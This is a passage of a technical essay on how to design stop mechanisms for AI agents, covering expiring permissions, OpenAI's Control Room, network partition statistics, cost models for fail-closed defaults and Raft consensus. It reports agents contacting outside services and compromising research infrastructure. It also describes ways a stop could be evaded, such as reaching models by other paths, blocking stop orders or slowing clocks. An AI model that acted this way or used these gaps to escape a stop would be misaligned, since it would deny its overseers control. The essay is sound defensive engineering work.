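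A clock that stops is more dangerous than one that drifts, because it never reaches the deadline. Gray and Cheriton explain that a lease breaks if the holder's clock runs too slowly or the server's too fast, while the opposite errors only cause extra traffic. They suggest putting timestamps in the messages so that either side can detect a bad clock. A clock can stop without any hardware fault. The usual clock that Linux programs use to measure intervals doesn't advance while the machine is suspended, so an engine that resumes after an hour's suspension could treat an expired permission as valid. An engine should instead use the Linux clock that counts suspended time.

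### Checking more often

The simplest engine checks the permission only when a request arrives, then generates the whole answer. *G* is then the time it takes to generate the longest answer. If that answer is 10,000 tokens and the engine generates fifty tokens a second, *G* is 200 seconds, and the bound rises from 35 seconds to 230.

Rechecking the permission during the generation lowers this bound. The engine doesn't need to contact the authority each time, because it already has the expiry time and can compare it with its own clock in far less than a millisecond. If it does this before each token, *G* shrinks to the 20 milliseconds that one token takes, and the bound becomes 30.026 seconds, almost all of which is *L*.

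The bound covers only the agent's output. If an agent's last tokens were a command for another computer to copy a database, the copying continues after the agent has stopped.

A smaller *L* stops jobs sooner but gives the authority more checks to handle. Gray and Cheriton calculate the load for *N* machines that each read a file *R* times a second. Each check covers the read that caused it and about *RL* more before the lease expires, so the server handles *NR*/(1 + *RL*) checks a second. (They shorten *L* slightly to allow for message delays.) The table applies this formula to 10,000 jobs that each request output twice a second. The inputs are again illustrative, and *G* is 5 seconds.

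| Permission length *L* | Checks per second | Output ends within |
|---|---|---|
| None: ask at every request | 20,000 | 5 s plus the delay of one reply |
| 1 s | 6,667 | 6.0 s |
| 5 s | 1,818 | 10.0 s |
| 30 s | 328 | 35.0 s |
| 5 min | 33 | 305.1 s |

Going from no permission to a 5-second one removes more than nine tenths of the load. Lengthening the permission from 30 seconds to 5 minutes saves only about 300 checks a second and may let a stopped job run four and a half minutes longer. Gray and Cheriton found the same pattern in the V operating system. Without leases, consistency checks made up 30 percent of the server's traffic. Ten-second leases cut the checks to a tenth of that level, which left total traffic only 4.5 percent higher than it would have been with leases that never expired. They used a trace of a single machine's file accesses, though, and the load from AI jobs may be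 quite different.

Somewhat longer permissions work better over long distances. For a network with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, Gray and Cheriton calculate that ten-second leases slow responses by 10.1 percent compared with leases that never expire, and thirty-second leases by 3.6 percent. An engine can avoid most of this delay by renewing early, which also keeps it running through short faults. If it requests renewal every ten seconds and retries every second after a failure, a 30-second permission survives any cut of up to almost 20 seconds. The drawback is that idle jobs keep renewing too.

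The Andrew file system, which the paper discusses, tried both extremes. Its prototype checked with the server each time a program opened a file, and the checks overloaded the server as the system grew. A later version relied on the server to announce changes. If an announcement didn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the cut-off machine could use old data until its next attempt to contact the server, up to ten minutes later. A stop system built this way would leave a cut-off agent running for up to ten minutes, or longer if a failed check-in didn't halt it.

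An authority could also reduce its load by covering many jobs with one permission. Gray and Cheriton use a similar method for files that have many readers but rarely change, such as the standard commands on a workstation. The server regularly sends every machine a message that extends all the leases on these files at once. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next message and waits for the old lease to lapse. An authority could likewise send each site a message every ten seconds that renews permission for all its jobs except those the authority has stopped. The authority's load would then depend on the number of sites and hardly at all on the number of jobs.

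But the site did not request such a message, so the engine has no request from which to start counting. A message that the network delayed for a minute could revive a job that the authority had stopped in the meantime. The message must therefore include either the time the authority sent it, which requires synchronised clocks, or a fresh number that the site supplied a moment earlier.

### OpenAI's Control Room

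On Monday 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that works in much this way. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks all the work in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation, and can stop any of it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, goes through the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and its code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
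2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A cache stores recent authorisations, because of the sheer number of requests.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier, and Control Room marks the job as terminated.
5. Control Room refuses the job's later requests. At most 35 seconds after the instruction arrived, the model can produce nothing more for that job.
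6. If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, the system denies every request for output.

The cached authorisation seems to function as an expiring permission, and OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the whole bound. That figure matches the worked example above only because of the values chosen there. Raj attributes the delay to the cache but doesn't say how long a cached answer lasts or how much of the 35 seconds, if any, allows for a generation already under way.

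In its introduction, OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene". NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes a more exact statement, in which they start when Control Room receives the instruction. The two moments are normally almost the same, but if a network fault separates the person who decides from Control Room, the 35 seconds may start long after the decision.

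NDTV also reports that OpenAI is working to bring the figure down to zero. On a healthy network, OpenAI could get close by broadcasting each stop to the engines instead of waiting for cached answers to expire. The guaranteed maximum delay is harder to reduce, because an engine that has lost contact will act on a cached "yes" until it expires. The maximum therefore can't be shorter than the lifetime of the cache. Without a cache, every request has to wait for an answer from Control Room, and the delay is still not quite zero.

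OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because, as Raj explains, research jobs' code is scattered and changes constantly, while all output passes through a few uniform code paths in the engines. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a stop applies to every model and engine that the job uses, but the job's own program may keep running. That program can't get more output from a model through the controlled engines, but it could presumably still carry out instructions that a model had already written.

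A job that reached a model by another path would bypass the check. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, mentions that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. It also reports that OpenAI introduced failing closed in stages. At the time of the announcement, the rule already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research in the following days. Until then, a Control Room outage would probably have left some less advanced models running.

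Control Room covers only research. Raj reports OpenAI's explanation that its public systems are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down. Control Room therefore isn't direct evidence about a public service on three sites, where halting every request during an outage would affect customers as well as researchers.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL notes that the company had disclosed no independent benchmark results, and no numbers on how often it had used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms. A convincing test would cut a cluster off from Control Room without warning, issue a stop, and record when the last engine in the cluster stopped producing tokens.

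How OpenAI replicates the service matters for the same reason. OpenAI says it built Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, which suggests some redundancy, but Raj does not say how many copies exist or how they agree on which jobs have ended. If there is only one copy, its failure halts all the research it governs. If there are several, a copy that has missed a termination could keep authorising the job, and the 35-second figure would no longer hold unless OpenAI had allowed for this.

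### The time it takes to decide

A fast stop helps only after somebody orders it. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in one of its training runs contacted an outside service. The timings come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian summary of the company's report. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the contact, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV reports that somebody shut it down by hand.

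A delay of 35 seconds would have been about 0.4 percent of the two and a half hours (9,000 seconds), so eliminating it would have made almost no difference in this case.

OpenAI had already set a deadline for such decisions in August, when it said teams should pause an activity if they couldn't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Thirty minutes is about fifty times as long as Control Room needs to deliver a stop, and the September run went on for five times as long as the deadline allowed.

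Permissions that expire don't shorten the time a reviewer takes to decide whether to stop a job, because the authority keeps renewing them until somebody records a stop. A company could have the authority refuse to renew permission for any job with an alert that nobody had cleared within 30 minutes. The job would then end at most 30 minutes and 35 seconds after the alert, even if the reviewer hadn't made a decision. False alarms would halt some harmless jobs, but it's hard to judge how many without published figures on false alarms.

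Automatic decisions are faster still. The Insider reports that an AI model monitors the training of all of OpenAI's frontier models and can order Control Room to stop a job. If it does so as soon as it raises an alert, the 35 seconds become a much larger share of the total time. In September, though, the alert came only after 15 minutes.

### Expiring proof of the current policy

The same approach works for safety policies. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent may act only if the hardware has recently proved that it is applying the current policy. The check runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs there. The environment can use a procedure called attestation to prove to a remote server which program it is running.

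Attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, so doing it before each action would be slow. Sharma divides time into epochs and has the environment attest once in each. In the paper's healthcare example, where agents recommend doses of medicine, an epoch lasts 60 seconds. If more than an epoch has passed since the last successful attestation, the environment denies every action:

> *t* − *t*<sub>last attest</sub> > |*E*| ⟹ DENY, for all actions

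Here |*E*| is the length of an epoch and corresponds to *L*. Sharma calculates that if 5,000 agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, and a new policy arrives just after an epoch begins, the agents could make about 8,194 recommendations under the old policy, which stays in force for up to 59 seconds. The formula subtracts one second from the epoch without explanation, and using the full 60 seconds gives 8,333. It also leaves out clock drift and any action already under way, which a bound would have to include before an operator could rely on it.

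The paper is inconsistent about when a policy that arrives in the middle of an epoch takes effect. In its description of the engine, the policy takes effect at the next break between two actions, but in the calculation above, it waits for the next epoch. The delay is a second or so in the first case and nearly a minute in the second.

For urgent changes, such as the withdrawal of a drug, Sharma adds an emergency signal that forces a new attestation at once and is meant to take effect in under a second. False signals could keep the machines busy with attestations, so each signal needs a signature and the system accepts at most one every half epoch. A second emergency within 30 seconds of the first may have to wait. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker who blocks the signal leaves the old policy in force until the epoch runs out. Expiry limits the damage in this case, as it does when a stop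 order goes missing.

The design orders policies by counters called vector clocks instead of by timestamps, so it does not need a physical clock to decide which policy is newer. Sharma describes the design as independent of physical clocks, but the 60-second rule still requires a timer, and an attacker who could slow that timer would lengthen the epoch.

The evidence for the design is a bounded check of its logic. Sharma wrote a model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely, and used a program to explore every state the model could reach. The system permitted no forbidden action in any of the 324 distinct states. The model has one agent and three possible actions, and it leaves out realistic conflicts between policies issued at the same time. One of its five variables represents whether the network is up or partitioned, but none represents time, so the check can't have tested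 whether a cut-off machine halts after 60 seconds.

Enforcing policies in under a millisecond is still a design target in Sharma's paper, which lists measurements on real hardware as future work, including how quickly a machine halts when a partition outlasts an epoch. Control Room is already in use, but OpenAI is the only source for claims about its speed.

### Web certificates and chip licences

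The web has tested both approaches, checking for a cancellation and letting a permission expire, for much longer and on a much larger scale. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to tell the real site from an imitation. If somebody steals the key, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it. For many years, browsers that checked for revocations queried the issuer's server, and most accepted the certificate if the server didn't respond.

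Browsers failed open because a breakdown at one issuer would otherwise have made every website with its certificates unreachable. But a thief who can steer a user to a fake site often controls part of the network in between, and can also block the browser's request to the issuer, which made the check useless against the attacks it was meant to stop.

Certificates also expire, and the industry increasingly relies on this. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 days by March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days. A website that uses these has to keep obtaining new certificates, and a thief who blocks messages gains nothing once the old one expires.

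Even six days is far longer than the 30 seconds in the worked example. In that time, someone with a stolen key might do serious damage, as might an agent that somebody had tried to stop. Certificates also expire on a set date, so a device with the wrong date may accept an expired one. A permission that lasts a set number of seconds from the engine's own request needs only a clock that runs at about the right speed.

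Some proposals for governing AI would put expiring licences into chips. A chip would run at full power only while it held a current licence signed by the chip's maker or a government, and a smuggled chip would eventually stop because nobody would renew its licence. This could work without a network connection, since the owner could carry each new licence to the chip as a file.

The bound is weaker here because the chip's owner may be the adversary. The owner has physical access to the machine and can try to slow its clock or cut the clock's power, so *r* has no reliable limit. A licence can avoid clocks by covering a fixed number of operations instead of a period of time. The chip counts its operations and stops when it reaches that number. This limits how much work a smuggled chip can do but not when, so an owner could save an unused licence for years.

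If people had to deliver the renewals, licences of this kind would need to last far longer than 30 seconds, probably weeks or months. Licences that long would be of little use for halting an agent in the middle of an attack. And if the licensing office were out of action for longer than a licence lasts, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those in hospitals and power stations.

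## What a cut-off data centre should do

A permission should outlast most interruptions in a site's contact with the authority, so its length depends on how often these interruptions happen and how long they last. There is little public evidence on either, and most of it is more than ten years old.

### How often sites lose contact

*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which partitions occurred as often as once a week and took from tens of minutes to hours to repair. The studies covered very different networks. CENIC, which spans California, had a partition about once every four days. At Google, faults in switches that each connect a single rack of servers led to 40 partitions in two years, but such a fault isolates only that rack.

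The widest collection of incidents comes from aphyr and Bailis, in *The network is reliable*, a survey from 2013. (The engineer Kyle Kingsbury writes as aphyr.) These are its most useful figures:

| Network | Frequency | Duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft data centres | 40.8 link failures a day | Median about 5 minutes, longest a week | Often another link still works |
| HP's managed networks | 11.4% of support tickets concerned connectivity | Median 2 h 45 min for the most urgent tickets, 4 h 18 min for all | Covers only problems that somebody reported |
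| Google's Chubby service | 61 outages in 700 days | 52 ended within 30 seconds | Includes outages with other causes |
| One customer of a hosting company | 5 periods of partitions in 90 days | Not given | A single anonymous firm |

Chubby is the system most similar to a stop authority, because programs at Google query it to find out which of them may act. An engine with at least 30 seconds left on its permission would have kept running through 52 of Chubby's 61 outages. Of the nine longer outages, four came from network maintenance and two from suspected connectivity problems.

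aphyr and Bailis warn that the evidence is hard to generalise, since it depends on each company's equipment and software, and companies rarely share details. They call much of what engineers believe about such failures "guesswork and rumor". The survey was later published in ACM Queue, where a reader commented that people who don't get an alert at each automatic failover tend not to notice how common partitions are.

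Partitions aren't the main cause of outages. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) cites a study of 597 web and cloud outages between 2009 and 2015, in which network incidents contributed to 15 percent. The sample came from headlines and public incident reports, so it leaves out faults that customers never noticed.

Companies with their own networks may do better. Google runs Spanner, a database that spans many data centres, over private links. Its operators saw single data centres and whole regions lose contact with the rest, and once had to take machines down because traffic was failing in only one direction. But as of early 2017, the network had not caused a large Spanner outage. Long-distance cables are a weaker point for everyone. When several cables in the Red Sea failed in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its cloud traffic, and customers on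 routes through the Middle East had longer delays but mostly stayed connected.

A reasonable guess is that one site will be cut off between a few times and a few dozen times a year, usually for minutes and occasionally for hours. A company can soon replace this guess with its own data, because its engines can record every failed renewal.

### When the software makes it worse

An outage can last much longer than the network cut that caused it. In December 2012 GitHub, which hosts software projects, lost traffic between some of its switches for 90 seconds. Its file servers worked in pairs, and in some pairs each server treated the other as failed and sent it a shutdown order, a kind of stop order, without being able to check whether it was still running. The network delivered the orders once it recovered, so both servers shut down. Recovery took five hours, according to aphyr and Bailis.

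Alquraan and colleagues studied 136 failures of this kind in 25 widely used systems. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, Kingsbury's testing project, and found 32 themselves with a tool that injects network faults. They classed about 80 percent as catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees. Ninety percent gave the user no warning, and 21 percent left damage that persisted after the network recovered.

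These percentages describe failures that somebody found and considered important. The researchers excluded minor bugs and any failure that a simple crash could also trigger, so the study doesn't show how likely a given partition is to do damage. It's more useful as a list of things to test. In three of the databases, for example, a fault let a leader that had lost contact with the majority keep answering reads from its own copy. An authority built on such a database could keep renewing stopped jobs.

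Partial partitions caused 29 percent of the failures. In a partial partition, for example, Virginia and Singapore can't reach each other, but Dublin can reach both. This exposed a bug in MapReduce, a system for processing large data sets. Its central scheduler lost contact with the program in charge of a task and started the task again, although the first program was still running. Both copies finished and returned a result. If an AI company's scheduler did this with an agent that makes payments, the customer might pay twice. The scheduler should therefore wait until the first agent's permission has certainly lapsed before it starts a replacement.

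Traffic can also fail in only one direction. Alquraan and colleagues describe a server that received nothing but could still send its regular "I'm alive" messages, so its backup never took over. A site in that state would look healthy on an operator's screen but receive none of the stop orders sent to it. Expiring permissions work well here because the site can't renew them without receiving a reply.

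### The case for carrying on

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, builds many of its services for what it calls static stability. When something such a service depends on breaks, the service keeps running on its last known state without needing to make any changes. For example, AWS advises customers to keep enough spare machines running that they can lose a data centre without starting new ones, because the system that starts machines may be down too.

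On 20 October 2025 a fault in the address records of an AWS database disrupted the company's Northern Virginia region for much of a day. Customers couldn't start new virtual machines. AWS's management system held leases on its physical servers, and many of the leases expired over about two and a half hours. The servers needed a lease only to make changes, such as starting another virtual machine, so virtual machines that were already running kept running. When the database recovered, so many servers needed new leases at once that requests timed out before the system could complete them. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system, and the leases took another three hours to restore.

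If an AI company halts every engine when its permission expires, the engines could all request renewal at the same time when contact returns. The company would need enough capacity to handle all the requests at once, or it would need to have each engine wait a random time before sending its request.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage on 11 December 2024 in which inference failed because the company's control plane failed. OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines.

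1. From 2:51 p.m. Pacific time, OpenAI rolled out a new monitoring service to its clusters. It made every machine send expensive requests to the Kubernetes control plane, and the cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem.
2. The requests overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large clusters.
3. The machines that ran models could mostly work without the control plane, but they needed it to look up one another's network addresses. Each machine kept recent addresses in a cache, so at first little changed.
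4. Over the next 20 minutes the cached addresses expired, and the services failed.
5. Engineers knew the cause by 3:16, the minute customers began to notice. Removing the new service required access to the control plane, which was too overloaded to let them in.

They shrank clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface and added control servers, all at once. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

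OpenAI had not chosen to fail closed, but its dependence on address lookups had the same effect. The cached addresses behaved much like permissions that nobody could renew. They also hid the fault, so the rollout continued while the old addresses still worked. A long-lasting permission could likewise hide a broken authority, so an engine should raise an alarm when its first renewal fails rather than when it has to halt.

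The lockout in step 5 is a bigger worry for a stop system, because operators who can't get into an overloaded control plane to remove a faulty program can't get in to stop an agent either. OpenAI planned an emergency way in, and tests in which the control plane is taken away and the models have to keep working. It also wanted to separate the two planes so that important services wouldn't depend on the control plane.

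Control Room, which OpenAI announced nearly two years later, deliberately makes inference for research depend on a central service. The two policies are compatible because a company can remove accidental dependencies, such as address lookups, and keep the one that checks for stops. That check will then be the only reason an engine halts, and the company can decide how long to wait before halting it.

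### The case for halting

Static stability works well when old information is usually right and mistakes do little harm. A list of server addresses from ten minutes ago is nearly all correct, and a wrong entry causes a failed request. An old list of stop orders is also nearly all correct, but it may be missing the order to stop an agent that was breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

Stop orders may also be more likely during a network cut than at other times, because the two can have a common cause, such as an agent that floods the network or tampers with it. In the July incident, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, according to an opinion article in Gulf News.

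Halting also disrupts service less when only one site loses contact. If users in Singapore can still reach Dublin over the public internet, the company can send them there, and each request takes a fraction of a second longer. If the authority itself fails, every site loses permission at the same time and the company has nowhere to send users. Redundancy in the authority is therefore more valuable to a company that fails closed than to one that fails open.

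### Putting a price on the wait

An expiring permission is a compromise between these two positions, and a simple model shows how its length *L* should depend on the costs. Suppose a site is cut off *k* times a year and the lengths of the cuts are exponentially distributed with a mean of *m* minutes, so that a cut that has already lasted an hour has the same expected time left as one that has just begun. Downtime costs *c* a minute. Each year *v* stop orders are sent while the site is cut off, and running against a stop order costs *h* a minute.

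1. A cut outlasts the permission with probability exp(−*L*/*m*), and then leaves the site idle for another *m* minutes on average. Downtime therefore costs *k* · *c* · *m* · exp(−*L*/*m*) a year. (This assumes that the engine renewed just before the cut.)
2. A stopped job can run on for at most *L* minutes, so unwanted running costs at most *v* · *h* · *L* a year.
3. Lengthening the permission slightly saves *k* · *c* · exp(−*L*/*m*) for each extra minute and adds up to *v* · *h*. The total is lowest where the two are equal.

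> Yearly cost ≤ *k* · *c* · *m* · exp(−*L*/*m*) + *v* · *h* · *L*
>
> Best *L* = *m* · ln(*kc*/*vh*), or zero if *vh* exceeds *kc*

If *k* = 6, *m* = 10, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.01, the site is out of contact for an hour a year, and one stop order a century arrives during that time. If stop orders come at random times, that rate means about 88 a year in total. If a minute of unwanted running is 100 times as bad as a minute of downtime, the best *L* is 10 · ln 6, or about 18 minutes. If it is 1,000 times as bad, *vh* is 10, which exceeds the *kc* of 6, so the best *L* is zero and the engine should halt at the first check that gets no answer.

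Both results are more cautious than the inputs justify, because step 2 assumes the worst possible timing, in which every stop arrives just as the cut begins and the cut outlasts the permission. If stops come at random moments, some arrive when the permission has nearly or already run out, and some cuts end before the permission does, which lets the order through. The average unwanted running per stop is then *m* − (*m* + *L*) · exp(−*L*/*m*), and the best *L* becomes *m* · *kc*/*vh*. That is 60 minutes for *h* = 100 and 6 minutes for *h* = 1,000. The table gives the yearly loss under both assumptions, in units of one minute's downtime.

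| Permission length *L* | *h* = 100, worst timing | *h* = 100, random timing | *h* = 1,000, worst timing | *h* = 1,000, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 s | 58 | 57 | 62 | 57 |
| 5 min | 41 | 37 | 86 | 45 |
| 18 min | 28 | 15 | 190 | 64 |
| 60 min | 60 | 10 | 600 | 98 |
| Never expires | No limit | 10 | No limit | 100 |

With *h* = 100 and random timing, a permission that never expires performs practically the same as one that lasts an hour. A company that expected only accidents and believed these inputs would have little reason to let permissions expire. Most of the reasons for expiry are factors that the inputs omit.

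The exponential distribution is one weak point, because it implies that with six cuts a year, one longer than an hour happens about every 67 years. That seems too rare given HP's tickets and Microsoft's week-long repair. Real cuts seem to be a mixture of many short ones and a few very long ones, which favours shorter permissions. For example, if five of the six cuts last two minutes and one lasts 50, the mean is the same, and with *h* at 200 and worst timing, the exponential formula gives 11 minutes. The best length for these six cuts is two minutes, because that covers the five short ones, and a longer permission would only reduce downtime in the long one.

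A constant *h* may be an even worse description of harm. An agent can delete a database in its first second of unwanted running and then do little for ten minutes, or it can copy itself to other computers, after which the damage keeps growing whatever the site does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. No finite value of *h* fits the second kind, and if a company thinks a model could cause one, the formula returns zero. Harm can also continue after a halt, because instructions the agent has already sent, such as the payment in Gulf News's example, may still go through.

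### When somebody cuts the link on purpose

Anyone who can block the link can exploit either default. They can shut down the service at a site that fails closed, or keep a stop from reaching a site that fails open. In the second case, the attacker could be an agent with access to the site's network equipment.

An attacker can make the model's worst-case timing realistic by cutting the link when the stop goes out and holding it down. With *h* = 100, accidental cuts alone justify an 18-minute permission. Adding one hostile delay every twenty years raises *v* from 0.01 to 0.06, at which point *vh* equals *kc* and the best *L* is zero. Hardly anybody can estimate the rate of hostile cuts to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't reliably set *L* for a system that might face them.

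A longer permission does little to stop an attacker who wants a shutdown, because they can usually block the link until the permission lapses. A second link from a different provider, over a different route, makes both attacks harder. A company can also have engines try to renew through other sites, so that an engine in Singapore tries through Dublin when it can't reach Virginia directly.

Responders may cut the network too. On 20 August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as a stopgap until formal guidance is ready. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's view that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough. The NCSC wants controls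 that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

Cutting an agent off from its model is an effective way to stop it producing anything new, and it needs no message to the authority. Isolating the whole site is riskier because the stop channel, confirmations and monitoring data usually run over the same network. If the engines in Singapore fail open, responders who isolate the site leave the agents inside with every machine there, and can no longer stop them remotely or watch what they do.

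A safer sequence uses the stop channel first:

1. Record the stop orders and let them reach the site.
2. Block the agents' own connections, both to the outside and to the models, but leave the authority's link up.
3. Collect confirmations from the engines.
4. If the authority's link must go too, cut it and wait for the permissions to expire. Until the stop-time bound has passed, treat the site as running.

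In a fast-moving attack, responders may have to start with step 4. This still works if permissions are short-lived, because the isolated engines soon halt on their own.

Turner reports that the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network control has no external network access and a locally hosted model. A remote authority cannot stop such an installation or renew its permissions, so someone on the premises has to control the off switch or carry in renewals by hand.

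Gruetzemacher considers deliberate cuts on a much larger scale, up to segmenting national networks and shutting down power supplies, and expects them to cause severe collateral damage. He considers automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly suitable for accidents, but if an AI system is working against its operators, he thinks containment should last until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. When a data centre reconnects after an ordinary cable fault, its engines can resume as soon as they have fetched the current stop orders and renewed their permissions. After a deliberate isolation, resuming automatically would undo the containment, so the authority should have a stop in force for the whole site before its network returns.

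### Halting some functions and not others

A site can restrict some kinds of work and allow others. The most obvious way is to disable an agent's tools, such as those for sending email, running programs or moving money, while the model continues to answer questions in text.

This fits the general advice on agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other countries' cyber agencies, recommends never granting agents broad or unrestricted access. A company that already grants each tool as a separate permission can let some permissions expire earlier than others.

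The cost model can treat each permission separately. Suppose text accounts for 0.8 of the site's downtime cost and tools for 0.2, and that a minute of unwanted text costs 1 while a minute of unwanted tool use costs 1,000. With six ten-minute cuts a year and *v* = 0.01 for each, the best *L* is zero for tools and about 62 minutes for text, and the yearly cost is at most 13. If one permission covered both, the danger of the tools would force text to halt immediately too, and the yearly cost would be 60.

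This arrangement can fail in two ways. The text itself may be the reason for the stop, for instance if an account was extracting instructions for making a weapon, and then disabling the account's tools achieves nothing. Many customers also connect a model to their own programs, which read its output and carry out the commands in it. The site then receives an ordinary text request and has no tool to disable. A careful operator would set how long the text permission lasts according to the kind of account, and make it short for customers whose requests look automated.

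Agents also need a safe way to stop using a tool partway through a task. An agent that loses its permission halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave some in both and some in neither. It helps to define safe stopping points for each tool, and to count the time an agent takes to reach the next one as part of the delay.

A cut-off site could also finish its current jobs but accept no new ones, switch to an older and less capable model, or require on-site staff to approve every action. Turner explains that the NCSC distinguishes agents whose actions people approve in advance from agents that people merely watch. A site could move from the second arrangement to the first when it loses contact. This only works if staff are present, and few would be at three in the morning, which is one argument for the NCSC's suggestion that organisations at first run experiments in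 office hours.

The right default depends heavily on the work:

| Workload | Possible default on losing contact |
|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Tools off at once; text for up to an hour |
| Payment agent | Complete or cancel the payment in hand, then halt |
| Advice on medicine doses in a hospital | Continue for a limited time, show staff the age of the safety policy, and let them stop it locally |
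| Experiments with frontier agents | Save progress and halt at once |

Research is the easy case because a halted experiment loses some computing time and can usually resume from a saved state, while the agents involved may be the company's most capable and least tested. With *c* at 0.1 and *h* at 1,000, the model gives zero by a wide margin. OpenAI made the same choice for frontier research in Control Room.

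In a hospital, halting the model and leaving it running could both do serious harm. Doctors may depend on its advice, but a stop might mean that it has started recommending a dangerous dose. If *c* is 20 and *h* is 1,000, the best *L* is about 25 minutes. That estimate is very rough, but it suggests that *L* should be neither very short nor very long. The hospital should also have a way to work without the model, which would lower *c* by making a halt less harmful.

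A site's default behaviour has to be set before it is cut off, because it can't ask for instructions afterwards. Since the default depends on the type of work, users have a reason to mislabel their jobs. A research agent registered as a medical service, for example, would get an extra 25 minutes. The authority should therefore assign the label when the job starts and write it into the permission, along with what the engine may do at each stage after contact is lost.

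## Consensus groups for restarts and policy changes

Some changes to the control state need one order that every site follows. Recording a stop is not among them, because any site can add a stop to its own set and merge the sets later. But suppose Singapore has lost contact with Virginia and Dublin, and staff on both sides go on making other decisions:

- An agent that makes payments has halted. Operators in Singapore and Virginia each restart it, so two copies of the agent pay the same invoices.
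- Virginia replaces version 57 of the policy with a version 58 that bans agents from running code, while Singapore issues a version 58 that allows it.
- Ana, in Virginia, suspects that somebody has stolen Ben's password, and removes him from the list of authorised operators. Whoever is using Ben's account in Singapore removes Ana.

Merging the copies afterwards doesn't fix these problems, because both agents have already paid and combining the two removals would lock out Ana as well as the thief. If the removal with the latest timestamp wins, Ana may be locked out while the thief keeps access. Google's *Managing Critical State* warns that such rules can produce surprising results when clocks drift or the network splits. A restart that names the stops it lifts can't cancel a stop its author hasn't seen, but two people can still each carry out the same restart.

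A consensus group avoids these conflicts by majority vote. A change takes effect only after more than half of the group's servers have stored it at the same place in a shared list. Two sets of servers that can't reach each other can't both contain a majority, so at most one side of a partition can make such changes. A side without a majority has to wait, even to lift a mistaken stop on a job in its own building.

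The site that receives a stop order can halt its own engines, broadcast the order, and also submit it to the group. The broadcast makes the stop fast, and the vote sets a time after which the group will not renew the job's permission at any site, so the authority can calculate when the last output must have ended. If Singapore receives the order while it is cut off, it can halt its own jobs but cannot get the group to stop renewing permission at other sites.

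### How Raft agrees on one list

Raft is the best-documented way to run such a group. Ongaro and Ousterhout designed it to be easier to understand than earlier consensus algorithms (*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, 2014). Each server keeps a numbered list of changes, called a log. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader.

1. Every server starts as a follower and waits for regular messages, called heartbeats, from a leader. If none arrives within a set time, the election timeout, the follower adds one to the term number, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes.
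2. A server votes once per term, for the first acceptable candidate that asks. It refuses a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the later term or, if the terms match, the longer one. A candidate with votes from a majority becomes leader.
3. An operator's change goes to the leader, which adds it to the end of its log, marks it with the current term and sends it to the followers.
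4. A follower stores the new entry only if its log agrees with the leader's up to that point. If it doesn't, the leader works backwards until it finds where the two logs agree, and overwrites the follower's log from there.
5. Once a majority of the servers, including the leader, have stored the entry, the leader commits it, which means that it puts the change into effect and confirms it to the operator. The followers learn of this from a later message.

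Every server then applies the committed changes in the same order. If Ana's removal of Ben is entry 300 and Ben's removal of Ana is entry 301, each server can reject entry 301, because Ben no longer had the right to submit it.

Here is what happens if the Singapore server is leading term 7 when its site loses contact, and all three logs end at entry 211:

| Time | Singapore | Virginia and Dublin |
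|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Still acts as leader of term 7 | Receive no more heartbeats |
| 14:02:08 | Still acts as leader of term 7 | Elect Virginia leader of term 8 |
| 14:05 | Stores a new policy as entry 212 but can't commit it | Store a different policy as entry 212 and commit it |
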